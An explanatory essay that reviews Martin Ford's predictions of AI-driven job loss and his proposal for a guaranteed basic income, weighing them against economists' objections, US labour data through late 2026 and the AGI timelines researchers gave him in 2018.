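# Martin Ford on automation, unemployment and the views of leading AI researchers

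## Why does Martin Ford expect AI to leave many people without work, and what would he do about it?

Martin Ford is an American author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy. He earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Michigan, worked as an engineer for about four years, completed an MBA at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then started a small software company in Silicon Valley. In 2009 he self-published his first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*. He recalls in the ModernCTO podcast interview *Confronting the Jobless Future with Martin Ford* that he then emailed about a hundred literary agents and got one. The result was *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a bestseller that won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award. He revised it for a new edition in June 2026, having published *Architects of Intelligence* (2018)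 and *Rule of the Robots* (2021) in between. Ford also has a commercial interest in the subject. He worked with the French bank Société Générale and its subsidiary Lyxor on a stock market index of companies likely to profit from AI and robotics, and a fund that tracks it began trading in London in September 2018.

Ford expects AI to cause technological unemployment, a lasting loss of paid work because machines do it more cheaply and too few new jobs replace it. People have predicted this before and been wrong, and Ford (2015) himself describes the most awkward case for his argument in *Rise of the Robots*. In March 1964, a group of academics, journalists and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a report called *The Triple Revolution*. They predicted that automation would cause mass unemployment and that demand would then fall as consumers ran out of money, and they proposed a guaranteed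 income. US unemployment instead fell from just over 5 percent at the time to 3.5 percent by 1969.

Ford's position is so close to theirs that he has to explain why it should hold now when it failed then. He argues that computers still had decades of exponential growth ahead of them in 1964, and that today's machines can learn. He had also seen a small version of the change in his own company, he told Worrall in an interview for *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (2015). In the 1990s he sold his software on CD-ROMs with a printed manual, and paid a small firm in Berkeley to manufacture and ship them. Within a few years that firm had gone out of business, and software is now distributed over the internet.

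### Predictable work

Ford calls the jobs that machines could take over "predictable" rather than "routine", the usual word in discussions of automation. He told Tian and Mahajan (2015), in *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?*, that his test is whether another smart person could learn a job by studying a record of everything its holder had done. If so, a machine may someday learn it the same way, because machine learning works by extracting patterns from such records.

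This test applies regardless of pay or schooling, so it covers many jobs outside the factory. Fast-food cooks do predictable work, but so do lawyers who review documents, analysts who produce the same kind of report every month, and programmers who write code much like existing code. Ford's favourite example is the radiologist, who trains for at least thirteen years after high school and then interprets images, a task with plenty of past cases for software to learn from. He even thinks many desk jobs are easier to automate than some manual work. When Worrall mentioned a neuroscientist who expected AI to be good for cleaning toilets and not much else, Ford replied that this was backwards, because building a robot housekeeper is a tremendous technical challenge and creating software to do a graduate's office job is much less of one.

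In *A Wary Futurist's Take On Robots And The Future of Work*, Ford (2017) expected AI mostly to remove tasks rather than whole jobs, after which employers would combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. For example, if software takes over half of what ten clerks do, five clerks can handle the rest. He thought this could threaten half the workforce or more, and that the full effect might take 15 to 20 years to become obvious, or until 2032 to 2037.

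In the past, displaced farmhands found factory jobs, and when factories shed staff, service businesses were hiring. Ford thinks that route is closing because AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads into nearly every industry. He expects shops and restaurants to automate alongside factories. He grants that new industries will appear, but expects them to use labour-saving technology from the start, and cites Google and Facebook as early examples of companies with huge valuations and tiny workforces. In *The Future of Work*, Ford compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from over 22 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960. He answers the objection that people, unlike horses, can learn new things by arguing that machines can now learn too.

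Ford's argument depends mostly on that rejoinder. Electricity also spread everywhere without causing mass unemployment, so a technology's wide use is little evidence by itself that it will put many people out of work. Ford's argument also requires machines to learn new tasks about as fast as they arise in the economy.

Ford is sceptical about retraining for the same reason. A student can spend years qualifying for a profession while software learns its predictable parts. In the past, workers who changed industries mostly moved from one fairly routine job to another, but the jobs that Ford expects to survive call for creativity or unusual skill with people. He told Tian and Mahajan that "most people are average" and that not everyone can become a top scientist. He expects some jobs in which people work alongside AI, but not millions. Basic Books' *Rise of the Robots* (2026), the publisher's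 page for the new edition, says that more training and education "aren't going to work". For an individual, though, Ford agreed that college was nearly always better than the alternative. By his own 2015 figures, American graduates earned over 80 percent more per hour than people who had stopped at high school.

Ford's forecast does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the 2026 edition, he points out that virtually all jobs are specialised. A system that can do an accountant's work threatens the accountant even if it can do nothing else, so progress could stall well short of AGI and still leave a wide range of jobs exposed. This strengthens his case, because it does not depend on when AGI arrives. He makes the same argument about jobs in the ModernCTO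 interview, where he guessed that AGI was at least fifty years away, and in the 2026 excerpt, where he reports that many top experts think it might arrive within about five.

### The seven trends

Ford listed seven trends in the American economy as evidence that the change had already begun. All the figures below come from the 2015 edition. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

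| Trend | Ford's 2015 figures |
|---|---|
| Stagnant wages | A typical worker earned $767 a week in 1973 and $664 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, while productivity rose 107 percent |
| Falling labour share, soaring profits | The share slipped gradually from the mid-1970s and steeply after 2000 |
| Falling participation in the labour force | Among people aged 25 to 54, from about 84.5 percent in 2000 to just over 81 percent in 2013 |
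| Weak job creation and slow recoveries | The 2000s ended with virtually no more jobs than they began with; after the recession of December 2007, employment took until May 2014 to recover |
| Rising inequality | The top 1 percent of households took over half of the growth in national income between 1993 and 2010 |
| Worse prospects for new graduates | Incomes of young workers with only a bachelor's degree fell nearly 15 percent between 2000 and 2010 |
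| Polarisation and part-time work | Four groups of mid-level occupations shrank from 57.3 percent of the workforce in 1979 to 45.7 percent in 2009 |

Something clearly went wrong for American workers over those decades, but it is much harder to establish whether computers were the cause. Ford calls his technological explanation a "hypothetical narrative" and considers three others. He thinks trade with China was too small to be the cause, since Chinese imports made up less than 3 percent of US consumer spending. Finance grew from 2.8 percent of the economy in 1950 to 8.7 percent in 2011, and he accepts that it contributed to inequality but doubts that it destroyed routine jobs. Politics is the strongest alternative explanation. Unions had over a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s and about 7 percent by 2010. To argue that the cause wasn't purely American, Ford cites the economists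 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found a significant fall in the labour share in 38 of 56 countries. They connected it with falling prices for capital goods, which economists often credit to information technology.

The timing of wage stagnation is a problem for Ford's argument. The Economic Policy Institute, the Washington research group that supplied his chart of pay falling behind productivity, rejects automation as the explanation. Its indicators of automation rose quickly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when American workers had their best across-the-board wage growth in a generation. The indicators fell from 1973 to 1995 and again after 2002, when wages stagnated. If automation were the main cause of stagnant pay, one would expect roughly the reverse. Ford has a partial reply, based on research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that 92 percent of the job losses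 in mid-level occupations came within a year of a recession. Ford interprets this to mean that firms cut staff in a slump and then find they can manage without rehiring by using technology they already own, so investment and job losses need not coincide.

Ford's evidence has other weaknesses. Several of the data series end in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, though he notes that job growth was already poor by the end of 2007. The gap between pay and productivity also narrows significantly if both are adjusted for inflation with the same price index. Ford admits this in a footnote but argues that the index understates the inflation workers face. Khosla (2016), in *Book Review*, adds that Ford gives too little weight to weaker overtime rules and a rigid minimum wage. Ford claims only that information technology played a significant part, "though not necessarily dominant", and leaves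 the rest to economic historians. That is a fair reading of his evidence, so his forecast has to depend on what AI can do from now on.

### Universities and hospitals

Ford said in 2015 that two big sectors, higher education and health care, had resisted automation. He thought this made things worse, because families with stagnant pay also faced soaring bills for both.

In education, Ford had looked to massive open online courses, which let one lecturer teach very large numbers of students. The Citizen's Income Trust's *Martin Ford, Rise of the Robots*, a review of the British edition, says that many of the courses were good but that nobody could reliably validate the certificates students earned. A credential that employers trusted as much as a degree would solve that problem. In health care, Ford blamed the market more than the technology. Truthdig's *When Robots Run the Show*, a critical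 review, quotes his view that technology was unlikely to lower costs until the industry's structural problems were resolved. Nobody had yet built the robots needed to automate care of the elderly, a fast-growing source of jobs.

The Truthdig reviewer, who had graded college essays for decades, thinks Ford misread the universities. The reviewer argues that tuition rose in many states because legislatures put prisons and health care first, and that the best teaching changes people, which works in small groups and has little to do with delivering information. If that is right, no certificate will be enough. A larger difficulty for Ford is that universities and health care, both very large sectors, can keep hiring for as long as they resist automation. Until then, they are an exception to his claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go. In the 2026 excerpt, Ford mentions a Microsoft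 system that the company says is up to four times more accurate than doctors on particularly hard diagnoses, which bears on the technical obstacle to automating health care but does not fix the broken market.

### The consumer demand argument

Ford's most distinctive idea is that automation can deprive businesses of customers. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, he compares the economy to a vast tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a consumer, and its brightness represents that person's purchasing power. Panels along the walls represent the goods and services businesses are trying to sell. A few lights dim when one firm replaces its staff with machines, but the whole tunnel darkens when firms all along it do the same. Businesses then have fewer and poorer customers, however cheaply the machines make the goods.

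A hypothetical example shows why no firm stops this by itself. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people who earn $50,000 each. It saves $50 million a year in wages. If those people spent a thousandth of their pay on its products, it loses $50,000 in sales, a negligible amount. But the other $49.95 million was income to other businesses, and their layoffs reduce this company's sales in turn. A firm that kept its workers for the public good would bear the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit. Martin Ford makes the point with an old story, which Barker highlights in a short review, *Rise of the Robots*. Henry Ford II asks the union leader Walter Reuther how he will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

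Ford still held this view in June 2026. In *Początek końca kapitalizmu?*, the Polish newspaper Puls Biznesu's version of a Danish interview, he again said that one company can raise its profits by replacing its workers, but that when entire industries do so, consumers begin to disappear. He warned that this could be the beginning of the end of capitalism.

The difficulty with this argument is that the money a firm saves on wages turns into profits or lower prices. Lower prices leave every remaining customer with more to spend, and the owners who receive the profits can spend or invest them. Total demand falls only if owners try to save more than businesses want to invest, and even then a central bank can cut interest rates or a government can borrow and spend. Investment in the AI boom is large enough that it could replace a lot of household shopping. In his 2026 excerpt, Ford puts the 2025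 outlay of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $410 billion.

Ford can answer that investment has to earn a return eventually, and that mass-market industries need many buyers, since one billionaire will not buy ten thousand washing machines. He noted in 2015 that the top 5 percent of households already accounted for nearly 40 percent of spending. But that figure also counts against him, because the economy kept going with its spending concentrated at the top. Ford makes a good case that an automated economy would produce different things for fewer people, and that it might be prone to slumps. Predicting collapse requires further assumptions about how the rich save and how governments respond. Even if the economy prospered by selling yachts and data centres to the owners of machines, everyone else would still lack an income, so there would still be a case for a remedy.

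### A guaranteed basic income

Ford's remedy is a guaranteed basic income, a regular state payment to every adult whether or not they work. He presents it as a way to save capitalism, and often reminds conservatives that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek supported a guaranteed income. People would spend the money at private shops and on rent to private landlords, and the government would not need to run anything. He dislikes the main alternative on the left, a government job for anyone who wants one, because it would require a massive bureaucracy, whereas the state already has a system for sending out cheques.

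According to Barker, the 2015 edition proposes a payment of $10,000 a year. The United States had roughly 250 million adults at the time, so the gross cost would be $2.5 trillion a year, when the whole federal budget was around $4 trillion. The net cost is much lower, because the gross figure counts the full $20,000 paid to a couple even if they pay $20,000 more in tax and end up no better or worse off. An article from the World Economic Forum (2017) used this reasoning to cut the cost of a $3 trillion scheme to about 30 percent of the headline figure. The same proportion would bring the cost of Ford's scheme down to some $750 billion, and savings on existing welfare programmes could reduce it further. However, the tax office would still have to collect the larger sum, and people respond to tax rates.

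Barker also reports Ford's claim that the scheme would effectively pay for itself through growth and higher tax revenue. This is hard to believe, because if governments take about a quarter of national output in tax, recovering $750 billion would require $3 trillion of extra output a year, around a sixth of the American economy at the time.

Ford told ModernCTO that the money could come from taxes on companies, which would replace the wages they no longer pay and leave their total costs the same. He called this a very simplistic way to look at it. Taken literally, it would give a firm no reason to buy the machines, because the firm would owe in tax everything it saved on wages. The tax would have to leave owners part of the gain, or fall on profits in general. Ford would start with a very low payment, perhaps a token one, and raise it as the problem became more evident.

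He would also make the amount depend on certain conditions, above all education. Someone who finishes high school or passes an equivalency exam would get somewhat more than someone who drops out. Otherwise, he fears, struggling teenagers would have a strong incentive to leave school and live on the payment. This worry is slightly odd given that he thinks education will not protect people from automation, and it suggests that he values schooling for more than the wages it can bring.

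Reviewers tended to find Ford's proposal for a basic income logical but politically unrealistic. Partridge's *Rise of the Robots*, a round-up of reviews, quotes Edward Luce of the Financial Times, who saw logic in the remedy "but not much realism". Ford himself called it extraordinarily difficult politically. He has still found large audiences for it. He discussed basic income with the White House chief of staff in 2016, and his 2017 TED talk on the themes of his book had three million views by the time ModernCTO interviewed him. In The Future Organization's *Martin Ford Transcript* (2018), he estimated that speaking engagements took up 60 to 70 percent of his time.

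Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, took the combination of automation and basic income further than any other politician. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes his plan to give every American adult $1,000 a month. A review of Yang's book in World Literature Today puts the cost at $1.3 trillion a year on top of existing welfare programmes. Yang proposed a value-added tax and cited a Roosevelt Institute estimate that the payments would enlarge the economy by about 13 percent. In a $19 trillion economy, growth of that size would bring in about $600 billion if a quarter of it went to tax, a little under half the cost. Yang had Ford on his podcast in June 2026 to talk about the new edition.

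Trials give fairly reassuring evidence that people who receive free money do not stop working. Khosla describes two in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where families received grants worth about 30 percent of a poverty-line household's monthly spending. Villagers worked more than before, and more of them ran a small business alongside their farm. Khosla warns against generalising from this, and poor farmers who lack capital are a special case. In the United States, the nonprofit OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. It reported in 2024 that they worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. The Berlin association Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people in Germany €1,200 a month for three years, and reported in 2025 that they worked as many hours as people without the payment. A permanent income might have a larger effect,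 because recipients who know that the money will stop have a good reason to keep their jobs. If Ford is right about the future, this matters less, since an economy short of jobs loses little when some people stop looking for one.

But none of these trials could test the demand argument. Participants spent their money in an economy where nearly everyone else still earned wages, and the cash came from donors, not from taxes on firms that had automated. Alaska comes closer. It has paid its residents between $1,000 and $2,000 a year for decades, but that is too little to live on, and the money comes from oil. A real test would need an economy in which machines had already eliminated a large part of total wages and a government that taxed the machines' owners to replace that lost income.

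## Have economists and the job market borne him out?

No economy yet fits that description. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from about 5.5 percent in May 2015, when *Rise of the Robots* came out. Many economists expected as much, though their objections to Ford vary in strength. One of the best known, David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, now shares some of Ford's expectations.

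### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

People who lost work to machines in the past generally found other work. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in American occupations back to 1880. They note that a larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964, the year of *The Triple Revolution*. They also found less occupational change from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they studied. This is also awkward for Ford, because those years cover much of the period in which he saw the disruption beginning.

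Much of the work that replaced lost jobs was of kinds nobody had foreseen. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Ford told Puls Biznesu in June 2026 that it was hard to imagine which new jobs could make up for changes on the scale he expects. That argument is weak by itself, since a forecaster in 1940 would have had the same trouble imagining web developers. His better argument is that machines can now learn the new jobs too. History can't settle that, because no earlier machine could learn.

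Ford debated AI's effect on jobs with the economist Betsey Stevenson in October 2025, in *How AI Will Impact the Future of Work*, an episode of the podcast On with Kara Swisher. Stevenson teaches at the University of Michigan and was chief economist at the US Department of Labor in 2010 and 2011. In *On with Kara Swisher*, a short summary of the episode for an online business community, Rigney reports that Ford expected AI and robotics to displace at least half the workforce. Stevenson expected new opportunities after some painful transitions. They agreed that AI differs from earlier technologies because it competes with human intelligence, which had been people's advantage over machines.

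Stevenson had given her reasons at more length in a 2024 talk, covered in *AI Will Cause Jobs to Evolve* from the Ford School of Public Policy (named after President Gerald Ford). She put the gain in national output from AI over a decade at 1.1 percent on a conservative estimate and 8 percent at the extreme. But she called the 8 percent figure static because it assumes everyone keeps doing what they do now, whereas technological revolutions move people into new and more productive jobs. She also expected the change to be slow, since only 3.9 percent of companies had adopted AI as of 2023 and big innovations rarely raise productivity until firms reorganise their work around them.

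Stevenson and Martin Ford disagree less about remedies than about employment. On the podcast *On with Kara Swisher*, Stevenson argued for an AI dividend, which would pay consumers when they deal with companies that use their data (Ford School of Public Policy). In 2026 she proposed lower taxes on human workers and higher taxes on capital investments such as AI, according to the Ford School of Public Policy. Her proposals are close to Martin Ford's basic income, which taxes on companies would fund. *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (Stevenson, 2018) had already treated the effect on jobs and the distribution of the gains as separate questions. A dividend could be worth having even if everybody keeps their job, so her case for it doesn't depend on whether Martin Ford is right about employment.

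Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, makes an objection that is supposed to hold even if machines become better than people at everything. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas with all her time, and Adam can grow only 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. If she grows bananas and trades him one for 3 carrots, they both gain. This is comparative advantage, and it means Adam still has something useful to do.

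Having a comparative advantage does not mean that Adam can live on what he earns. The example assumes one Betty with limited time, but software is easy to copy. If anyone could run another Betty for $10 a day, carrots would cost about $1 each to grow and nobody would pay Adam more than $8 a day for his eight. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something in 1960, but their work wasn't worth the price of their feed. Hendrickson's objection is therefore much stronger while computing power is scarce and expensive than it would be if AI labour became nearly free.

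### Tasks and whole jobs

Autor's objection is that a job combines several tasks. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he argued that automating some of a worker's tasks usually makes the rest more valuable. American banks had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, yet teller jobs rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services to customers.

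Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If production needs many tasks, the essential ones that are hard to improve hold back the rest. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them instantly. The worker can now finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, but each still depends on the one-hour task that AI can't do.

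Whether this saves anyone's job depends on how much more of the product people want. Ford's example of ten clerks becoming five assumes that the amount of clerical work stays the same. If halving its cost doubled the demand for it, all ten would stay. Demand for food grew much more slowly than farm productivity, and agriculture fell from about 41 percent of American employment in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Neither Ford nor his critics can say in general which case AI will resemble, because the answer differs by product.

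Autor has since refined his position. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that computers changed, inventory clerks and accounting clerks. Computers took over the expert parts of inventory clerks' work, so more people could do the job, which hurt pay. They removed the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, so the remaining work required more expertise. Pay rose for the accounting clerks who kept their jobs, but there were fewer of them, which is roughly the process Ford describes. Early in 2026 Autor said that in many cases he expected "fewer people doing this work", with more expertise among those who remain (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

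Radiology, Ford's favourite example, has so far supported the economists' view. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Ford was right that software could learn to read scans, but he treated reading them as nearly the whole job.

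### The missing productivity boom

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, each remaining hour of work should produce much more. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* puts American productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. Ford's forecast requires much faster growth. If half the workforce were removed over 20 years with no loss of output, output per hour would have to double, which takes growth of about 3.5 percent a year. If the economy also grew by 2 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by roughly 5.6 percent a year.

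The economist Robert Gordon doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to make a big difference. He has a bet with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford over whether American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported that Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025, but quoted Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs as calling AI's effect on the whole economy still "quite negligible". Tyler Cowen of George Mason University told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025 that AI might add about half a percentage point a year to growth, because human institutions would be slow to use it.

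Ford also answers that companies are slow to adopt AI. In February 2025, according to Great Leadership's *Futurist Martin Ford on AI, Jobs, and the Future of Work*, he stressed the gap between what AI could do and what firms were using it for, since most were still testing it. This is reasonable, and Stevenson says much the same about reorganising work. But the argument defends his forecast while weakening his older evidence. If slow adoption explains the weak productivity growth of the 2010s, automation can't have been doing much damage to jobs in those years either.

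### The record of his forecasts

Ford's main forecast, that AI could threaten half the workforce or more, is not due until 2032 to 2037 by his 2017 timetable, but some of his warnings about particular jobs are old enough to check.

The introduction to a September 2017 interview with Ford listed truck drivers, cashiers and accountants among workers whose jobs automation was starting to take over. Government surveys counted about 1.75 million heavy-truck drivers that year and just over 2 million in 2023. Over the same period, the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.24 million to 1.44 million, while the number of cashiers fell from about 3.6 million to 3.3 million.

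Driverless cars now work, although they still have trouble with unusual situations. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If a full-time driver manages about 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. The technology arrived several years later than the most optimistic predictions, and its effect on the total number of driving jobs is still tiny.

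Ford's 2015 book featured Momentum Machines, a San Francisco company whose robot could make about 360 hamburgers an hour. The company opened a restaurant in 2018 under the name Creator and later closed it. American fast-food restaurants employed more people in 2024 than in 2015. In the excerpt from his 2026 edition, Ford still writes of fast-food automation as something to come, saying robots "will also begin to invade fast food restaurants, supermarkets" and other service businesses. He was more accurate about shops. Deming and colleagues found that employment in retail sales fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. But overall unemployment stayed low, so most of the people who would once have worked in shops evidently found other work.

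Amazon is a complicated case for both sides. Ford notes that it has more than a million robots in its distribution centres and that they should soon outnumber its human workers. But its workforce also grew, from about 230,000 in 2015 to over 1.5 million in 2024. Automation helped Amazon grow and hire, while some of the harm fell on shop assistants at its competitors.

His warnings about professional work were early. RadioWest's *Robots and the Future of Work* (2017) introduced him in July with the claim that AI might soon replace paralegals, journalists and even teachers. That December, KQED's *Futurist Martin Ford on the Threat of a Jobless Future* (2017) summarised his view that "good jobs" in law, health care and software design would disappear. The number of paralegals instead rose from about 310,000 in 2017 to 354,000 in 2023, and health care supplied a large part of American job growth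 in 2024 and 2025. Employment in software looks more like what he predicted, at least for people starting their careers.

He also had to change his mind about which abilities are safe. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of *Rule of the Robots* (2021) lists the three that he thought protected a job: creativity, building complex relationships, and dexterity. By February 2025, the Great Leadership summary of his views listed creative content among the things AI was good at producing. His view of dexterity has changed less. The same summary describes electricians, plumbers and mechanics as much harder to replace than lawyers or programmers.

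Ford's forecast about COVID-19 was clearly wrong about employment in the short run. He told the BBC in April 2020 that the pandemic would make consumers prefer less contact with staff, which would open up new opportunities for automation. It did speed up online shopping. But if firms had used the slump to replace people permanently, as Ford believed they had after earlier recessions, jobs should have been slow to return. American employment passed its pre-pandemic level in about two and a half years, compared with more than six years after the recession that began in December 2007. By March 2022 employers had about 12 million vacancies. Firms mostly tried to hire back the workers they had laid off.

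### The seven trends since 2015

The shortage of workers also raised pay for low earners. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that this had undone about a quarter of the four-decade rise in the wage gap between high and low earners. The other figures below come from US government statistics and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, except for Deming and colleagues' finding on polarisation.

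| Ford's trend | What happened after 2015 |
|---|---|
| Stagnant wages | Median weekly pay for full-time workers rose roughly 8 percent after inflation by 2024 |
| Falling labour share | It continued to fall, to 53.8 percent of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947 |
| Falling participation in the labour force | It reversed: the rate for people aged 25 to 54 rose from about 81 percent to nearly 84 percent in 2024 |
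| Weak job creation and slow recoveries | Jobs recovered quickly after 2020, but growth was very weak from 2025 |
| Rising inequality | The gap between high and low wages narrowed after the pandemic |
| Worse prospects for new graduates | They remained poor: 5.8 percent of recent graduates were unemployed in early 2025, more than among workers in general |
| Polarisation | It ended: low-paid and mid-level occupations both lost ground to highly paid ones |

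Participation is the trend most damaging to Ford's case, since it is the closest to his central claim about jobs. As AI improved over a decade, the share of people in their prime working years who had or were seeking work rose. The labour share supports him on a different point. Owners of capital can take a growing part of national income while nearly everyone still has a job, which would be a reason to redistribute income even if mass unemployment never comes.

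### The job market in late 2026

The newest figures are weaker. The 6,000 jobs lost in November are a tiny fraction of the nearly 160 million on American payrolls, but a growing economy would normally add jobs, and hiring has stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people American employers typically lay off or dismiss each month for all reasons. Goldman also estimated that construction connected with data centres had 319,000 more jobs than it would have had if its earlier trend had continued.

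Layoff announcements are a poor measure of what worries Ford. Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a firm that stops hiring beginners has no layoffs to announce. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) looked for this drop in entry-level hiring in records from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI. According to a speaker at the *Stanford Leadership Forum 2026*, they classed software developers and customer service agents as highly exposed and home health aides as barely exposed.

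In the August 2025 version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since generative AI spread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. The 13 percent estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as high interest rates leading a company to cut all its hiring. Interest rates could still matter if firms respond by cutting junior programmers first.

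Economists at the New York Fed have proposed remote work as a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, where beginners are harder to train, so employers may prefer experienced people. The Stanford researchers found that their result held when they excluded occupations suited to remote work, which suggests that remote work is not the full explanation. The two causes could also reinforce each other, since employers have more reason to replace beginners with software when training them is expensive.

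Autor called the evidence "inconclusive" in early 2026 and mentioned tariffs as well as interest rates. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, AI has probably had little effect on overall employment but may be part of the reason graduates face a tough market. That seems about right. Ford said in *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job* (June 2015) that he worried most about his seven-year-old daughter and her peers. They are now about 18, a few years younger than the workers in the Stanford study.

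Forecasts still differ widely. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, with Goldman Sachs, which expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point during the transition. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggested in November 2026 that AI would take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

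### Learning on the job

Ford remains confident in his long-run prediction. He told Puls Biznesu that a significant part of society would inevitably be unable to find traditional work. In the 2026 excerpt he says that the timing for office jobs will depend heavily on progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In an August 2026 interview, he said he thinks AI won't take most jobs until models learn on the job.

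New employees are often not very useful at first, but over some months they learn which customers need careful handling, which figures the boss distrusts and what went wrong last time. Companies do most of a language model's training before release, and the model does not normally change as it works. It can consult notes or records of earlier conversations, but Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is a poor substitute for the way people improve with practice. If he and Ford are right, a model can beat an accountant on an accounting exam and still be a worse replacement for the accountant than its score suggests.

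This fits comfortably with Ford's claim that mass job losses don't require AGI only if developers build many specialised systems, each able to learn within its own field. One such system could learn a company's accounts on the job without being able to do physics or run a hospital. But Ford is talking about most jobs, and a single system that could pick up the work in almost any office as a person does would be very close to AGI as he defines it.

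The condition also weakens his old test for predictable work. If models must learn on the job, records of past work are evidently not enough for many jobs, because people never wrote down much of what they know or because the work keeps changing. That would help explain why so many of the jobs he considered exposed have lasted.

Even success in the lab might not affect jobs suddenly. Narayanan (2026), who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no single milestone in a company's lab will put everyone out of work. He still expects jobs to change radically and people to have to adapt a lot. Ford has also remarked on slow adoption, so a few years without mass job losses after models become able to learn on the job would not refute him.

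A longer period of stable employment would count against Ford. If AI models were cheap and widely used, and five or ten years later about 80 percent of people aged 25 to 54 still had jobs, with pay rising for middle and low earners, he could no longer attribute the lack of job losses to limited technology or slow adoption. The economists' view that people move to new work would have passed its most important test. It would also count against him if the young people now missing from occupations exposed to AI had found other jobs that paid as well. His forecast would gain support if job losses spread from beginners to experienced workers outside a recession, while productivity grew by the 3.5 percent or more a year that it requires.

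## What did leading AI researchers tell Ford in 2018, and what do they say now?

Ford's forecast depends on what machines will be able to learn, but he is not an AI researcher. In 2018 he interviewed leading researchers for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book that an editor at Packt, a technical publisher, had suggested. He spoke to 23 people between February and August, nearly all of them for at least an hour, and asked everyone about jobs and the economy, the path to AGI, and the risks.

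Packt's staff transcribed the conversations and edited them for clarity, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text. The book is therefore a good record of what these people were willing to defend in public, and a poor record of anything they let slip. Ford picked them himself. Seven had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet, and 19 worked in the United States. A few weren't AI researchers at all: Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, and Bryan Johnson is an entrepreneur whose company makes brain interfaces. Counting heads among them is weak evidence about the field, but they did give their reasons at length. Evan Ackerman, who reviewed the book for IEEE Spectrum, thought its disagreements were the best guide to the state of AI, according to Mind Matters' *What Are the “Architects of Intelligence” actually designing?*

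### Guesses about human-level AI

Ford asked each person for the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of AGI, which he also calls human-level AI. Five declined. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, told him it was "useless to guess a date because we have no clue." Of the 18 who answered, only two let Ford print their names. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer then working at Google, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

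| Year given | Number of people | Years from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | 11 |
| 2036 | 1 | 18 |
| 2038 | 1 | 20 |
| 2040 | 1 | 22 |
| 2068 | 3 | 50 |
| 2080 | 1 | 62 |
| 2088 | 1 | 70 |
| 2098 | 2 | 80 |
| 2118 | 3 | 100 |
| 2168 | 2 | 150 |
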